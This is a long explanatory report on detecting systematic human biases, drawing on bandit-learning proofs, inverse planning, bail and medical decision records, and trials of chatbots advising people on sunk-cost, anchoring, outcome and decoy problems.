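This theorem allows the planner to be anything at all, but *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem can remain even when the observer knows how a person learns and what kind of bias to look for. In the paper's model, a user chooses repeatedly among several options, each with its own fixed but unknown success rate, like a taxi driver trying different routes to the airport. The user keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option. Before each choice,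 the user draws one value at random from each range, picks the option with the highest draw, and then updates on the result. This rule, known as Thompson sampling, explores at first and gradually settles on the best option.

The observer sees which options the user picks, but not how they turn out. Biechy and colleagues restrict it this way because a deployed system usually can't see the true outcomes, and if it relied on the user's own account of them, it might reproduce the user's bias.

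The first bias they consider is a fixed distortion of feedback. The user recognises a success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ then appears to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

In one of their simulations, u is 0.75 and v is 0.15, which gives these rates:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
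|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Rate the biased user perceives | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

Now imagine an unbiased user in a different world, where the second row gives the true rates. If both users start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to make any given first choice. After the same choice, they are equally likely to record a success, and so to reach any given set of updated beliefs. The same reasoning applies to every later choice, so the two users are equally likely to produce any given sequence of choices, however long. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance of bias will still think so after a million choices. In simulations of up to 800 choices, statistical classifiers were right 50 per cent of the time, as the proof implies.

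The result holds only when the observer does not know how well the options really work. In the same simulations, an observer who saw the true outcomes gradually learned which user was biased. Records of outcomes can therefore reveal errors that choices alone do not, and the economist Ashesh Rambachan's test for systematic errors uses such records.

In the second model, which covers confirmation bias, the distortion depends on what the user already believes. The user notices every success but misreads some failures as successes, more often as their confidence grows. A driver who is sure that a route is fast remembers a late trip as more or less on time. That raises the driver's confidence, which makes the next late trip easier to overlook. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user can stay with an inferior option forever, unless they start out thinking that a rival might succeed almost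 every time. They call this the confirmation trap. In one simulation, users initially favoured an option that succeeded half the time, although another succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Of 4,000 biased users, 1,824 got stuck on their initial favourite. After 1,000 rounds, the biased users' shortfall from always choosing the best option was 17 times that of unbiased users.

Inexperience can look like bias for a while, but its effects fade. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a learner whose average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can find out what is best for this learner just by copying its latest choice, but still can't work out how much better that choice is than the alternatives. Copying would fail badly with a user in the confirmation trap, because that user's settled habit is the mistake.

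### Testing a user with staged failures

Biechy and colleagues found that an observer can detect strong confirmation bias by deliberately making the user's favourite option fail. An unbiased user notices the failures, loses confidence and switches to another option, while a user with strong confirmation bias reads most of the failures as successes and keeps choosing the same option.

They tested two versions. In the first, the user has to keep choosing the option while it fails. In the second, the user chooses freely, and the option fails whenever they pick it. With equal numbers of biased and unbiased users, the first version classified users with 95 per cent accuracy after about 16 rounds, and the second after 27. An unbiased user experienced about 16 staged failures in the first version and 10 in the second.

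However, these figures describe an extremely biased user, who by the simulation's formula initially registers only about one failure in 3,600. With a weaker bias, where the user initially registers about one in nine, the forced version needed 24 rounds to reach 95 per cent accuracy, and the free-choice version hadn't reached it after 600. Ordinary confirmation bias is presumably much milder than that, so the test may be of little use for most people.

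Staged failures also do not help detect some fixed distortions. A user who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success will recognise every staged failure, just as an unbiased user would, so they cannot be used to tell the two users apart.

A language model made only partial use of the evidence from these tests. Biechy and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the record of choices and staged failures and asked whether the user was biased. Its accuracy levelled off at 68 per cent in the forced version and 55 per cent in the free-choice version. Its confidence scores were more informative, and at best a biased user scored higher than an unbiased one 92 per cent of the time. The model mainly had trouble choosing the score above which to call a user biased.

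Biechy and colleagues proved only that a fixed distortion can't be distinguished by watching alone, so whether watching could reveal confirmation bias remains open. They also don't know which interventions would expose a fixed distortion in a user who sometimes mistakes failures for successes. All their users were simulated, and real people have habits, changing goals and varying attitudes to risk, any of which could look like bias in such a test.

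Testing users this way would raise serious ethical problems. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that sixteen failures in a row would frustrate users and might drive them away. They would ban fabricated outcomes and allow tests only when the user consents, the stakes are low and the user can verify the contrary evidence. An assistant could, for instance, show the volunteer real complaints about the hotel and observe the response. Inventing complaints would be deceptive, and the result would also be hard to interpret. For example, a driver who knows a route well and dismisses a week of staged delays as bad luck would look biased but be right about the route.

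### Assumptions that make inference possible

Since some assumption is unavoidable, researchers have tried to find reasonable ones. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, specify a few biases in advance and infer them together with the person's preferences and beliefs. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures the person's impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. Thirty days earlier, the same two rewards are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when the day comes.

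This bias can show up in the route someone takes. In one of their examples, a person sets off towards a vegetarian cafe, comes to a donut shop on the way and goes in. Someone who had wanted donuts all along would have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop, and someone firmly set on the cafe would have walked past. The route fits someone who prefers the cafe from a distance but gives in to temptation up close. The program uses Bayes' rule to weigh many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error by how well each predicts the route.

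In a harder case, the person went to the donut shop twice and to the cafe once, taking a long route to the cafe to avoid the shop. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent agreed, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, which is barely distinguishable from an even split. This also only compares the program's answer with other people's opinions, because nobody could check what an imaginary walker truly preferred.

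The method is only as good as its list of possible biases. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in simulations that treating a systematically biased person as merely error-prone can be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour. With the right model, though, a bias can reveal more about preferences than perfect rationality would. In their example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not they care about speed, but a short-sighted driver who cares about speed pulls out to overtake, which reveals the preference. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, however, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that every practical model of how preferences lead to behaviour will contain some error, so it matters how much error an inference can tolerate.

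Assuming that the goal is known makes the bias easier to find. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) made this assumption in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, which used 1,000 simulated drivers, each with its own tendency to notice or ignore ice, traffic cones and parked cars. From the drivers' routes, they estimated the biases about ice and cones well, but the bias about parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car was ten times that for hitting a cone, so the drivers usually paid attention to parked cars whatever their bias, and the bias had little effect on their routes. If this holds for people, some of the biases that could do the most damage may be the hardest for an assistant to detect.

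Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead of listing them in advance. They still had to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also needed either some tasks where the person's goal was known, or the assumption that the person was close to rational. They then simulated people with various biases moving around a grid, inferred the goals from the movements, and measured how much of the available reward a planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals:

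| Method | Average share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is perfectly rational | 67% |
| Assume the person is rational apart from random errors | 80% |
| Learn the planner, with some goals known | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a near-rational one | 86% |
| Learn the planner with no such starting point | 3% |

The last row illustrates the theorem about planners and rewards. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, the method with no starting point predicted 72 per cent of the person's moves on new grids, compared with 64 per cent for the method that started near rationality. Yet the better predictor was almost useless for working out what the person wanted. An assistant that predicts its user's choices well may therefore still misunderstand the user's goals.

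Learning the planner also reduced the reward collected, because the neural network only approximated it. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planner collected 98 per cent of the reward, while the learned planner with some known goals collected 87 per cent. The network dates from 2019, and a newer one might narrow this gap, but it would still need the assumptions.

An assistant can also ask people what their aims are. In the formalism, though, an answer is one more piece of behaviour, and using it requires assuming that people describe their aims fairly accurately. That assumption is reasonable, but people have only partial insight into their own biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann point to evidence that even the order of questions can change what people say they value. Some tools avoid judging the answers by showing people their inconsistencies and letting them decide what to revise.

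People judge each other's mistakes every day and often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable. The experiments by Evans and colleagues suggest what some of these assumptions are. People who had seen the walker head for the cafe on earlier trips mostly explained the donut stop as giving in to temptation. Those without this background more often supposed that the walker preferred that branch or didn't know about the nearer one.

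A language model has presumably absorbed many of these assumptions from human writing, which would explain why GPT-4o's inferences about people's preferences matched human ones so closely. But the assumptions are not universal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. They also cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known problem about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A machine that relies on such assumptions may therefore call behaviour biased when people in some cultures would consider it good sense.

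### When an apparent bias is a good strategy

Another objection is that a departure from logic or probability theory may not be an error even when the person's goal is clear. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2018) argues in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* that researchers too readily find biases where there are none, a tendency he calls the "bias bias". He instead judges a rule of thumb by how well it works in the environment where people use it, a standard called ecological rationality.

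One of his examples, which Collins quotes in *The Behavioural Economics Guide 2016 (with an intro by Gerd Gigerenzer)*, is a rule that a shop's customers count as inactive if they have bought nothing for nine months. The rule ignores almost everything the shop knows, but it is likely to work well if the other information matters little, there is little data and customers' habits change often. This can happen because average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. A crude rule with a bias of 5 and no variance has an average squared error of 25. An elaborate rule with no bias but a variance of 100, because it has too little data to learn from, has an average squared error of 100. Switching to the elaborate rule would remove the bias but make the predictions worse.

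Gigerenzer's school also argues that some biases come from the choice of test questions. *Four perspectives on human decision making* (Collins) describes the school's finding that people look overconfident in quizzes about cities, but not when the cities are chosen at random. If a quiz has unusually many trick questions, people who rely on normally good clues will be wrong more often than they expect. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, complain that researchers in the tradition of Tversky and Kahneman designed almost every experiment to show people breaking some rule of rationality.

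The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths take another approach, resource-rational analysis, which counts the cost of thinking. A person should use the strategy with the highest value of

expected benefit of the resulting decisions − cost of the time and effort spent thinking

Banerjee and colleagues use a version of this in their model of driving. A driver who is overtaking benefits from tracking the car ahead and the cars in the next lane, but can ignore a car parked at the roadside, which saves effort and leads to the same decision. Anchoring may have a similar explanation. If people start from a number and adjust it step by step, it makes sense to stop when another step would take more effort than the extra accuracy is worth, even though the estimate stays too close to the starting number.

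Researchers who study heuristics and biases can accept that heuristics are usually useful. But a useful heuristic can still fail in a particular case, and the person using it would probably want to know when it does. Some errors are hard to defend in any environment. Brown, in *Ecological Rationality*, recalls Tversky and Kahneman's example of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most people say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gigerenzer's side replies that people may take "likely" to mean "fitting the description", in which case they have given a sensible answer to a different question.

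Resource-rational explanations also risk being too flexible. Almost any behaviour is optimal under some assumption about how much time and effort thinking takes, just as any behaviour fits some goal, so these explanations are convincing only if researchers can measure that time and effort independently. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that redefining biases as optimal will work in practice. Explaining a habit as optimal in the environment where humans evolved also requires people's goals to roughly match what evolution selected for, and they clearly do not.

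The disagreement affects what an assistant should do about the volunteer. It should point out the sunk cost error if it follows the heuristics-and-biases tradition, but first consider how well the volunteer's habit works if it follows Gigerenzer. A club that never moves a confirmed meeting will sometimes miss a better room, but none of its members will go to the wrong building.

A resource-rational assistant would speak up only if the likely improvement justified the effort of reconsidering. It would also have to consider how its own help changes which choices are sensible. Sticking with the first booking may be sensible for a busy volunteer working alone, but less so when an assistant can compare the rooms in seconds.

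An assistant could test whether a habit works well by looking at how similar past decisions turned out, but a single conversation rarely contains that information.

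## Finding systematic errors in records of decisions and outcomes

Courts, hospitals and employers make many similar decisions and often record what happened next. Researchers can search those records for errors that no single conversation would reveal. The best-known example is bail in the United States. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York City asks its judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. Researchers can't show that someone's choices are biased without assuming what that person wants, and in this case they can base the assumption on the city's rule.

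### Judges compared with an algorithm

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on New York bail cases from 2008 to 2013. It used only information the judges had at the hearing, such as the current charge and the defendant's criminal record. In their simulations, choosing whom to jail by predicted risk could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

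The judges did worst with the most dangerous defendants. They released 48.5 per cent of those whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent. Of those released, 56.3 per cent failed to return to court, and police rearrested 62.7 per cent.

Any such comparison has to deal with missing outcomes. The records show whether released defendants returned to court, including those the algorithm would have jailed, but not what jailed defendants would have done if the algorithm had released them. Estimating this from released defendants with similar records could mislead, since the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that nobody wrote down.

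Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing lenient and strict judges in New York, where cases are assigned almost at random and judges therefore see similar defendants. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would jail. How those defendants behave after release shows how some of the people jailed by strict judges would have behaved.

### Sunstein's case for algorithms

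The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes these results as evidence that algorithms can correct biases that persist despite years of professional training. In *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019), on the Oxford Law Blogs, he calls the judges' main error "Current Offense Bias". The judges treat high-risk defendants as low-risk when the current charge is minor, and low-risk defendants as high-risk when it is serious. The algorithm weights the charge more accurately.

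Sunstein's later lecture *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, adds "Mugshot Bias", from work by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan. They found that a defendant's photograph predicts the judge's decision even after controlling for race, skin colour and demographics. Judges are more likely to release people who look well-groomed or have wide faces. Sunstein says that nobody would know about either bias without the algorithm, which is plausible because each bias is a small effect spread over thousands of decisions.

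Critics reply that the predicted outcome isn't all that matters. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may care especially about violent crime or racial inequity. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. These results answer both concerns, but not the objection that a serious charge calls for more caution even when the risk is the same. For a judge who believes that, some of what Sunstein calls a bias would be a preference.

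Another reply is that the data reflect earlier injustice. Potts (2020), in a Roosevelt Institute brief, argues that risk assessment tools perpetuate the biases they were built on. The concern has a factual basis in New York. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants there to the disparate impact of release decisions rather than to differences in risk.

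Sunstein points out that the algorithm does not receive the defendant's race. If it were set to jail as many people as the judges do, it would jail 32 per cent of Black defendants and 24 per cent of Hispanic defendants, close to the judges' own figures. If it were set to allow as much crime as the judges do, it would jail 40.8 per cent fewer Black defendants and 44.6 per cent fewer Hispanic defendants. But if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, arrest records overstate their risk. An algorithm that predicts arrests would then repeat the error and still score well when tested against the same records. This problem affects missed court dates less, though an algorithm that predicts them may still use past arrests as an input.

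### How a record can rule out every excuse

A judge who departs from the algorithm may have made a mistake, but may also have different priorities or know something that isn't in the file. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test of whether any priorities and private knowledge could justify the judge's decisions. If none could, Rambachan concludes that the judge is making systematic prediction mistakes.

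The test starts from what a judge with accurate beliefs would do. Let p be the probability that a defendant will fail to appear, J the harm of jailing someone who would have come back, and F the harm of releasing someone who doesn't. Jailing is the better choice when

p × F > (1 − p) × J, or equivalently p > J / (J + F)

The right-hand side is the judge's threshold. It is 50 per cent if both errors are equally bad, and 20 per cent if a missed court date is four times as bad as a needless detention. Everyone the judge releases should have a risk of missing court at or below the threshold, and everyone the judge jails should have a risk at or above it. So no group of released defendants should miss court more often than a group of jailed defendants would have if released. Private knowledge doesn't change this, since it only helps the judge put people on the correct side of the threshold.

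Without further assumptions, however, the test can never detect an error. If the threshold may vary with every detail of a case, a judge who frees defendants who habitually miss court and jails those with clean records might just be more reluctant to jail the first group. If the missing outcomes could be anything, every jailed defendant might have fled if released, and the judge might have foreseen it. Rambachan proves that either possibility alone could explain any pattern of decisions without error.

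Researchers can deal with the varying threshold by using an exclusion restriction. They list the characteristics, such as age, that may affect how the judge weighs the two harms, and assume that everything else affects the decision only as a sign of risk. Under this assumption, a judge may be more lenient towards young defendants on principle, but can treat a previously missed court date only as evidence that the defendant will miss another.

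Random assignment limits what the missing outcomes could be. In an invented example, two judges each see 200 defendants of the same age, and chance differences between their cases are small enough to ignore.

| | Serious charge, clean record | Minor charge, several missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants before each judge | 100 | 100 |
| Lenient judge releases | 90, of whom 9 fail to appear | 80, of whom 34 fail to appear |
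| Most failures possible if everyone were released | 9 + 10 = 19 | 34 + 20 = 54 |
| Strict judge releases | 50, of whom 5 fail to appear | 60, of whom 24 fail to appear |
| Failure rate among those the strict judge releases | 10% | 40% |
| Highest possible rate among those the strict judge jails | (19 − 5) / 50 = 28% | (54 − 24) / 40 = 75% |

The lenient judge jailed 10 of the 100 defendants with clean records, and 9 of the 90 released failed to appear. Even if all 10 in jail would also have failed, the total could be no more than 19. The strict judge sees the same kind of people, and 5 of those released failed to appear, so at most 14 of the 50 in jail would have failed, or 28 per cent. Yet the strict judge released people with several missed court dates, and 40 per cent of them failed to appear.

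This is a misranking because the released defendants were riskier than the jailed defendants could possibly have been. If the strict judge had swapped ten randomly chosen people between the two groups, the expected number of missed court dates would have fallen by at least 1.2, without changing the number of people in jail.

The conclusion that the strict judge makes a mistake depends on the exclusion restriction, which assumes that the charge doesn't affect the judge's threshold. If the judge instead jails people above 20 per cent risk for serious charges and above 45 per cent for minor ones, every number in the table fits those thresholds and the decisions no longer show a mistake. Sunstein's "Current Offense Bias" has the same problem. Rambachan notes that the comparison by Kleinberg and colleagues can identify errors only if priorities don't vary between defendants or between judges,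 and private information doesn't vary between judges.

### What the test found in New York

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, who decided 243,118 cases between 2008 and 2013. Using every recorded detail would have split the full sample of 569,256 cases into 134,062 types, with about four cases in each. He therefore sorted defendants into ten bands of predicted risk, using an algorithm trained on other judges' cases, and looked for misrankings between the bands. He did this under four assumptions about what could legitimately affect a judge's threshold:

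| What may affect the threshold | Judges who fail the test | After correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction matters because some of the 25 judges tested would fail by chance. The corrected results are the basis for Rambachan's headline finding that at least 20 per cent of the judges, or five of the 25, make systematic mistakes. The journal version (Rambachan, 2024) gives the same figure. The test allows race to affect the threshold, without endorsing this, to show that even a judge who deliberately discriminated could not have made these decisions with accurate beliefs about risk. The last row also gives Sunstein some support, because a harsher attitude to felonies doesn't explain the misrankings.

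The true share of judges who make mistakes could be much higher than the share who fail the test, because any uncertainty is resolved in the judge's favour. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, found that at least 64 per cent of judges failed when the outcome was either a missed court date or a new arrest. Under New York's rules, though, judges should consider only missed court dates, so some of those judges may have been predicting only that outcome and failed because the test also counted new arrests.

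Wherever the data were informative, the judges erred by under-reacting to differences in risk. Suppose one group of defendants fails to appear 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, but a judge acts as if the rates were 67 and 33 per cent. The odds of failing to appear differ sixteenfold between the groups (4 to 1 and 1 to 4), but the judge acts as if they differed only fourfold (2 to 1 and 1 to 2). The judge knows which group is riskier but treats the two too much alike. Rambachan suggests inattention as a possible cause, though his test can't establish what the cause is.

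All the largest misrankings involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest bands of predicted risk. Rambachan and Ludwig found that every judge passed when tested on only the middle six bands. Passing shows only that some set of priorities and private knowledge could justify the judges' decisions about those defendants, not that the decisions were right.

The exclusion restriction could also be wrong in a way that nobody can check from the data. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which the records leave out. A defendant who looks after small children may be more likely to miss a court date, and a judge may also be more reluctant to jail that person. Releasing such defendants out of mercy would then look like a prediction error. The data also predate New York's 2019 bail reform, so they are weak evidence of how judges there decide now.

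### Correcting the errors without replacing the judge

If mistakes are concentrated at the extremes, an algorithm could decide those cases and leave the rest to the judge. Rambachan simulated this for the judges who had failed the test. He scored each policy by the harm from missed court dates and needless detentions, and varied the weight of a needless detention relative to a missed date. Missing outcomes left a range of possible scores for each policy, so he compared the worst score in each range. By this measure, automating only the extreme cases was never worse than leaving the judges alone, and at best it improved the score by 20 per cent.

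Replacing the same judges entirely helped at many settings, but it made no difference or made things worse when a needless detention was counted as between 0.3 and 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date. At some settings the score fell by up to 25 per cent. Replacing the judges who had passed the test could also make things worse. Rambachan argues that this is because judges have useful information about ordinary cases that the algorithm lacks.

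Courts that use such algorithms usually let the judge overrule them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation but make the final decision. They compared the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants. Because the share is the same, a judge doesn't count as less accurate merely for being more lenient.

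On average, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. When they overruled it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges did no better than chance.

The stronger and weaker judges had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, although the stronger ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the recorded information in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they jailed more unrelated low-risk defendants. In a survey, they attached more importance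 to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges looked at mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail.

These results are less favourable to judges than Rambachan's, but the two studies cover different cities and use different methods. Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes by extrapolating from lenient judges, which gives a definite answer, whereas Rambachan reports only a worst case. Both studies still imply that a single rule about who makes the final decision will be wrong for some people. A court would do better to let only the strongest judges overrule the algorithm, but it would need a long record of each judge's decisions to identify them.

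Adding an accurate risk score can also create a bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, some with a risk score. Without the score, the chance of jail was 59.5 per cent for affluent defendants and 45.8 per cent for poor ones. With it, the chance was 44.4 per cent for affluent defendants and 61.2 per cent for poor ones.

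### Evidence from hospitals and prediction experiments

Emergency doctors face a similar problem when they choose which patients to test for a heart attack. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer compared doctors' testing decisions with an algorithm's estimate of each patient's risk. Untested patients have no test results, so, according to Rambachan, the researchers used differences in testing rates between days of the week that come from staffing and not from the patients.

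They found that doctors tested patients with predictably low risk and sent home others with predictably high risk, some of whom later became seriously ill or died. Paying doctors per test might explain why they tested too much, but not why they also tested too little. Doctors also gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain, much as judges do with the current charge. The evidence is better than for bail in one respect, because an untested patient can still have a heart attack that shows up in later records, whereas a jailed defendant can't miss a court date.

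Angelova and colleagues review other medical studies, which give conflicting evidence on whether experts should depart from a rule. One found that most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification, and that many doctors did no better than chance. Another found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

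The results of comparing human and machine prediction depend heavily on the conditions. An earlier experiment found that laypeople predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reproduced that result under similar conditions, but found that algorithms were more accurate than people on the three other datasets it examined. The gap was especially wide when people weren't told straight away whether each prediction was right. Judges rarely get such feedback, so the conditions in which people matched the algorithm were the less realistic ones.

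### Judgements that leave no record

Some everyday judgements leave usable records. A calendar shows how long someone expected a task to take and how long it took, and a bank statement shows what a holiday cost. An assistant with access to these records could find a habit of underestimating. The outcome is recorded whatever the person predicted, so the assistant would not have to solve the problem of missing outcomes. The same is true of travel times and household budgets.

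Systematic errors are harder to find in choices between options, because people see only the result of the option they took. Someone who turns down a job never finds out how it would have gone, and no closely matched person took it instead. Large decisions such as marriage or a change of career also happen too rarely for a pattern to emerge, and there is no agreed measure of success. Pooling many people's decisions would provide more data, but people who choose differently usually want different things, so their outcomes are hard to compare.

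Some outcomes may be largely unpredictable. Sunstein describes research by Samantha Joel and colleagues, who found that algorithms struggled to predict which strangers would be attracted to each other, even with a great deal of information about their traits and preferences. He also describes an experiment in which visitors to a website could download songs by unknown bands. Those who could see how often others had downloaded each song were split into eight groups, and almost any song could be a hit in one group and a flop in another, depending on the first few listeners. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but luck had a large effect on the rest. A record company that turned down a future hit may therefore have judged the song well.

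The volunteer's hotel booking is one of the hard cases. The club meets only once a year, nobody can see how the same meeting would have gone at the library, and members may not agree on what made it a good one. Records from a thousand other clubs might give some evidence about paid-for rooms in general, but for this booking an assistant has to work from what the volunteer says and from the reasoning itself.

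## What happens when an assistant advises people in biased situations

An assistant can advise people without knowing for certain that they are biased, and researchers have begun to measure the effects of such advice. BIT ran a trial in August 2025 using the volunteer's hotel booking and several other scenarios. It analysed answers from 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. Some worked alone, while others had access to "Pip", a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

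### Measuring a bias as a gap

BIT could not tell which individuals were biased, so it split participants at random between the £300 and £30 versions of the hotel problem. The measure of bias is the gap between the two halves:

gap = share who keep the hotel after paying £300 − share who keep it after paying £30

Among people with no assistant, about 52 per cent kept the hotel after the full payment and 23 per cent after the deposit, a gap of 29 points. Among people who had to consult Pip, the shares were about 32 and 16 per cent, a gap of 16 points. Pip therefore reduced the gap by 13 points.

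The share of people who kept the hotel fell in both cases, so more people chose the better room whatever the volunteer had paid. A smaller gap alone wouldn't show an improvement, because there would also be no gap if everybody kept the hotel.

The other scenarios work the same way. To measure outcome bias, BIT varied whether the taxi driver's passenger caught the flight. To measure the decoy effect, it varied whether the print-only magazine subscription was on offer. To measure anchoring, it first asked people whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below a random number, either 100 or 50,000, and then asked for their own estimate.

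BIT randomly assigned people to four groups. One had no assistant. People in the optional group could click to chat with Pip. Those in the required group had to send Pip at least one message before they could answer. The reflective group had the same requirement, but BIT instructed Pip to withhold answers and ask open questions, such as what a successful outcome would look like.

BIT says in its summary that participants in the required group see advice by default, but in its methods that they have to send a message first. The difference matters for repeating the experiment because writing a question takes more thought than reading a ready-made answer.

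### What changed when people had to ask

| Gap between the two versions | No assistant | Optional | Required | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost (percentage points) | 29 | 23 | 16* | 24 |
| Outcome bias (percentage points) | 32 | 26 | 10* | 25 |
| Anchoring (shift in the median estimate) | 24,000 | 10,000* | 2,000* | 20,000 |
| Decoy effect (percentage points) | 10 | 18* | 30* | 17 |

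An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group with no assistant.

Three of the four biases shrank in the required group, and the reduction in outcome bias was large. One label in BIT's regression table appears to be reversed, but on the most plausible reading, the share who chose the worse route after a missed flight fell from about 65 to 31 per cent, and the share who chose it after a successful trip fell from 33 to 20 per cent. The optional group improved less, presumably because some people never opened the chat.

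The anchoring result may be the least informative about reasoning, though it looks the most impressive. The true number of births is about 9,900 a day. Without an assistant, the median estimate was about 600 for people who had seen the number 100, and about 24,000 for people who had seen 50,000. In the required group, BIT's regression implies medians of about 8,800 and 9,700. Both are so close to the true number that Pip probably supplied the figure and people typed it in. BIT had told Pip it could give its best guess.

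Looking up the answer would have removed the anchoring effect just as well, without teaching anyone to resist an anchor. In the reflective group, where Pip was instructed not to give the answer, the random number still shifted the median estimate by about 20,000, which supports this explanation.

### Advice that strengthened a bias

The decoy effect grew in the required group. Without an assistant, the decoy, a print-only subscription, didn't make more people choose the £92 bundle, although it had in earlier studies. The share choosing the cheap online subscription fell by about 10 percentage points, but these people must have chosen the decoy itself, which costs as much as the bundle and offers less. In the required group, the share choosing the cheap subscription fell from about 85 per cent without the decoy to 55 per cent with it.

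BIT's own tests of Pip suggest why. When the decoy was absent, Pip sometimes called the expensive bundle a "price anchor" meant to mislead, which steered people to the cheap option. BIT considers this a misuse of the concept. When the decoy was present, Pip correctly explained that it pushes people towards the bundle, but still recommended the bundle as the most logical choice.

A follow-up question might have exposed the contradiction. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o the title question after its first answers. In one case, ChatGPT had explained why too much choice makes people less able to choose, but had not mentioned a review of 50 experiments that found an average effect close to zero. When asked whether it could be wrong, it said the effect was disputed. Hills tested only language models, so it remains unknown whether people who ask this question make better decisions.

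### Asking people to think for themselves

The reflective version of Pip did little to reduce the four biases. Its sunk cost gap was 24 points, not significantly different from the 29 points without an assistant. The gap narrowed because more people made the worse choice of keeping the hotel after paying the deposit, about 30 per cent compared with 23 per cent without an assistant. After the full payment, about 53 per cent kept it, almost the same as without an assistant.

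This is weak evidence against prompting reflection in general, because Pip's questions were broad. BIT gave Pip much the same instructions for every scenario, with suggestions such as considering another person's point of view. Asking which room the volunteer would choose if both had been free would address the sunk cost directly, but BIT did not test that question separately.

However, a second experiment reached a similar result. In *GenAI Improves Decision-Making*, Wyszynski, Westermann and colleagues (2025) had 434 people make decisions before and after one exchange with ChatGPT. Some people used ChatGPT with a standard system prompt (hidden instructions that set how it behaves), and others used it with a prompt to encourage reflection. The standard version significantly reduced the effect of biases in every scenario, and the reflective prompt did not add the further improvement the researchers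 had expected. Everyone in these two groups talked to ChatGPT, so part of the improvement might have come from considering the same problem twice.

Changing the order of events may work better than asking open questions. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the usual version of one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat alone would cost $1.10.

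| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No ChatGPT | 33% |
| ChatGPT available from the start | 49% |
| Own answer first: before seeing ChatGPT | 38% |
| Own answer first: after seeing ChatGPT | 67% |

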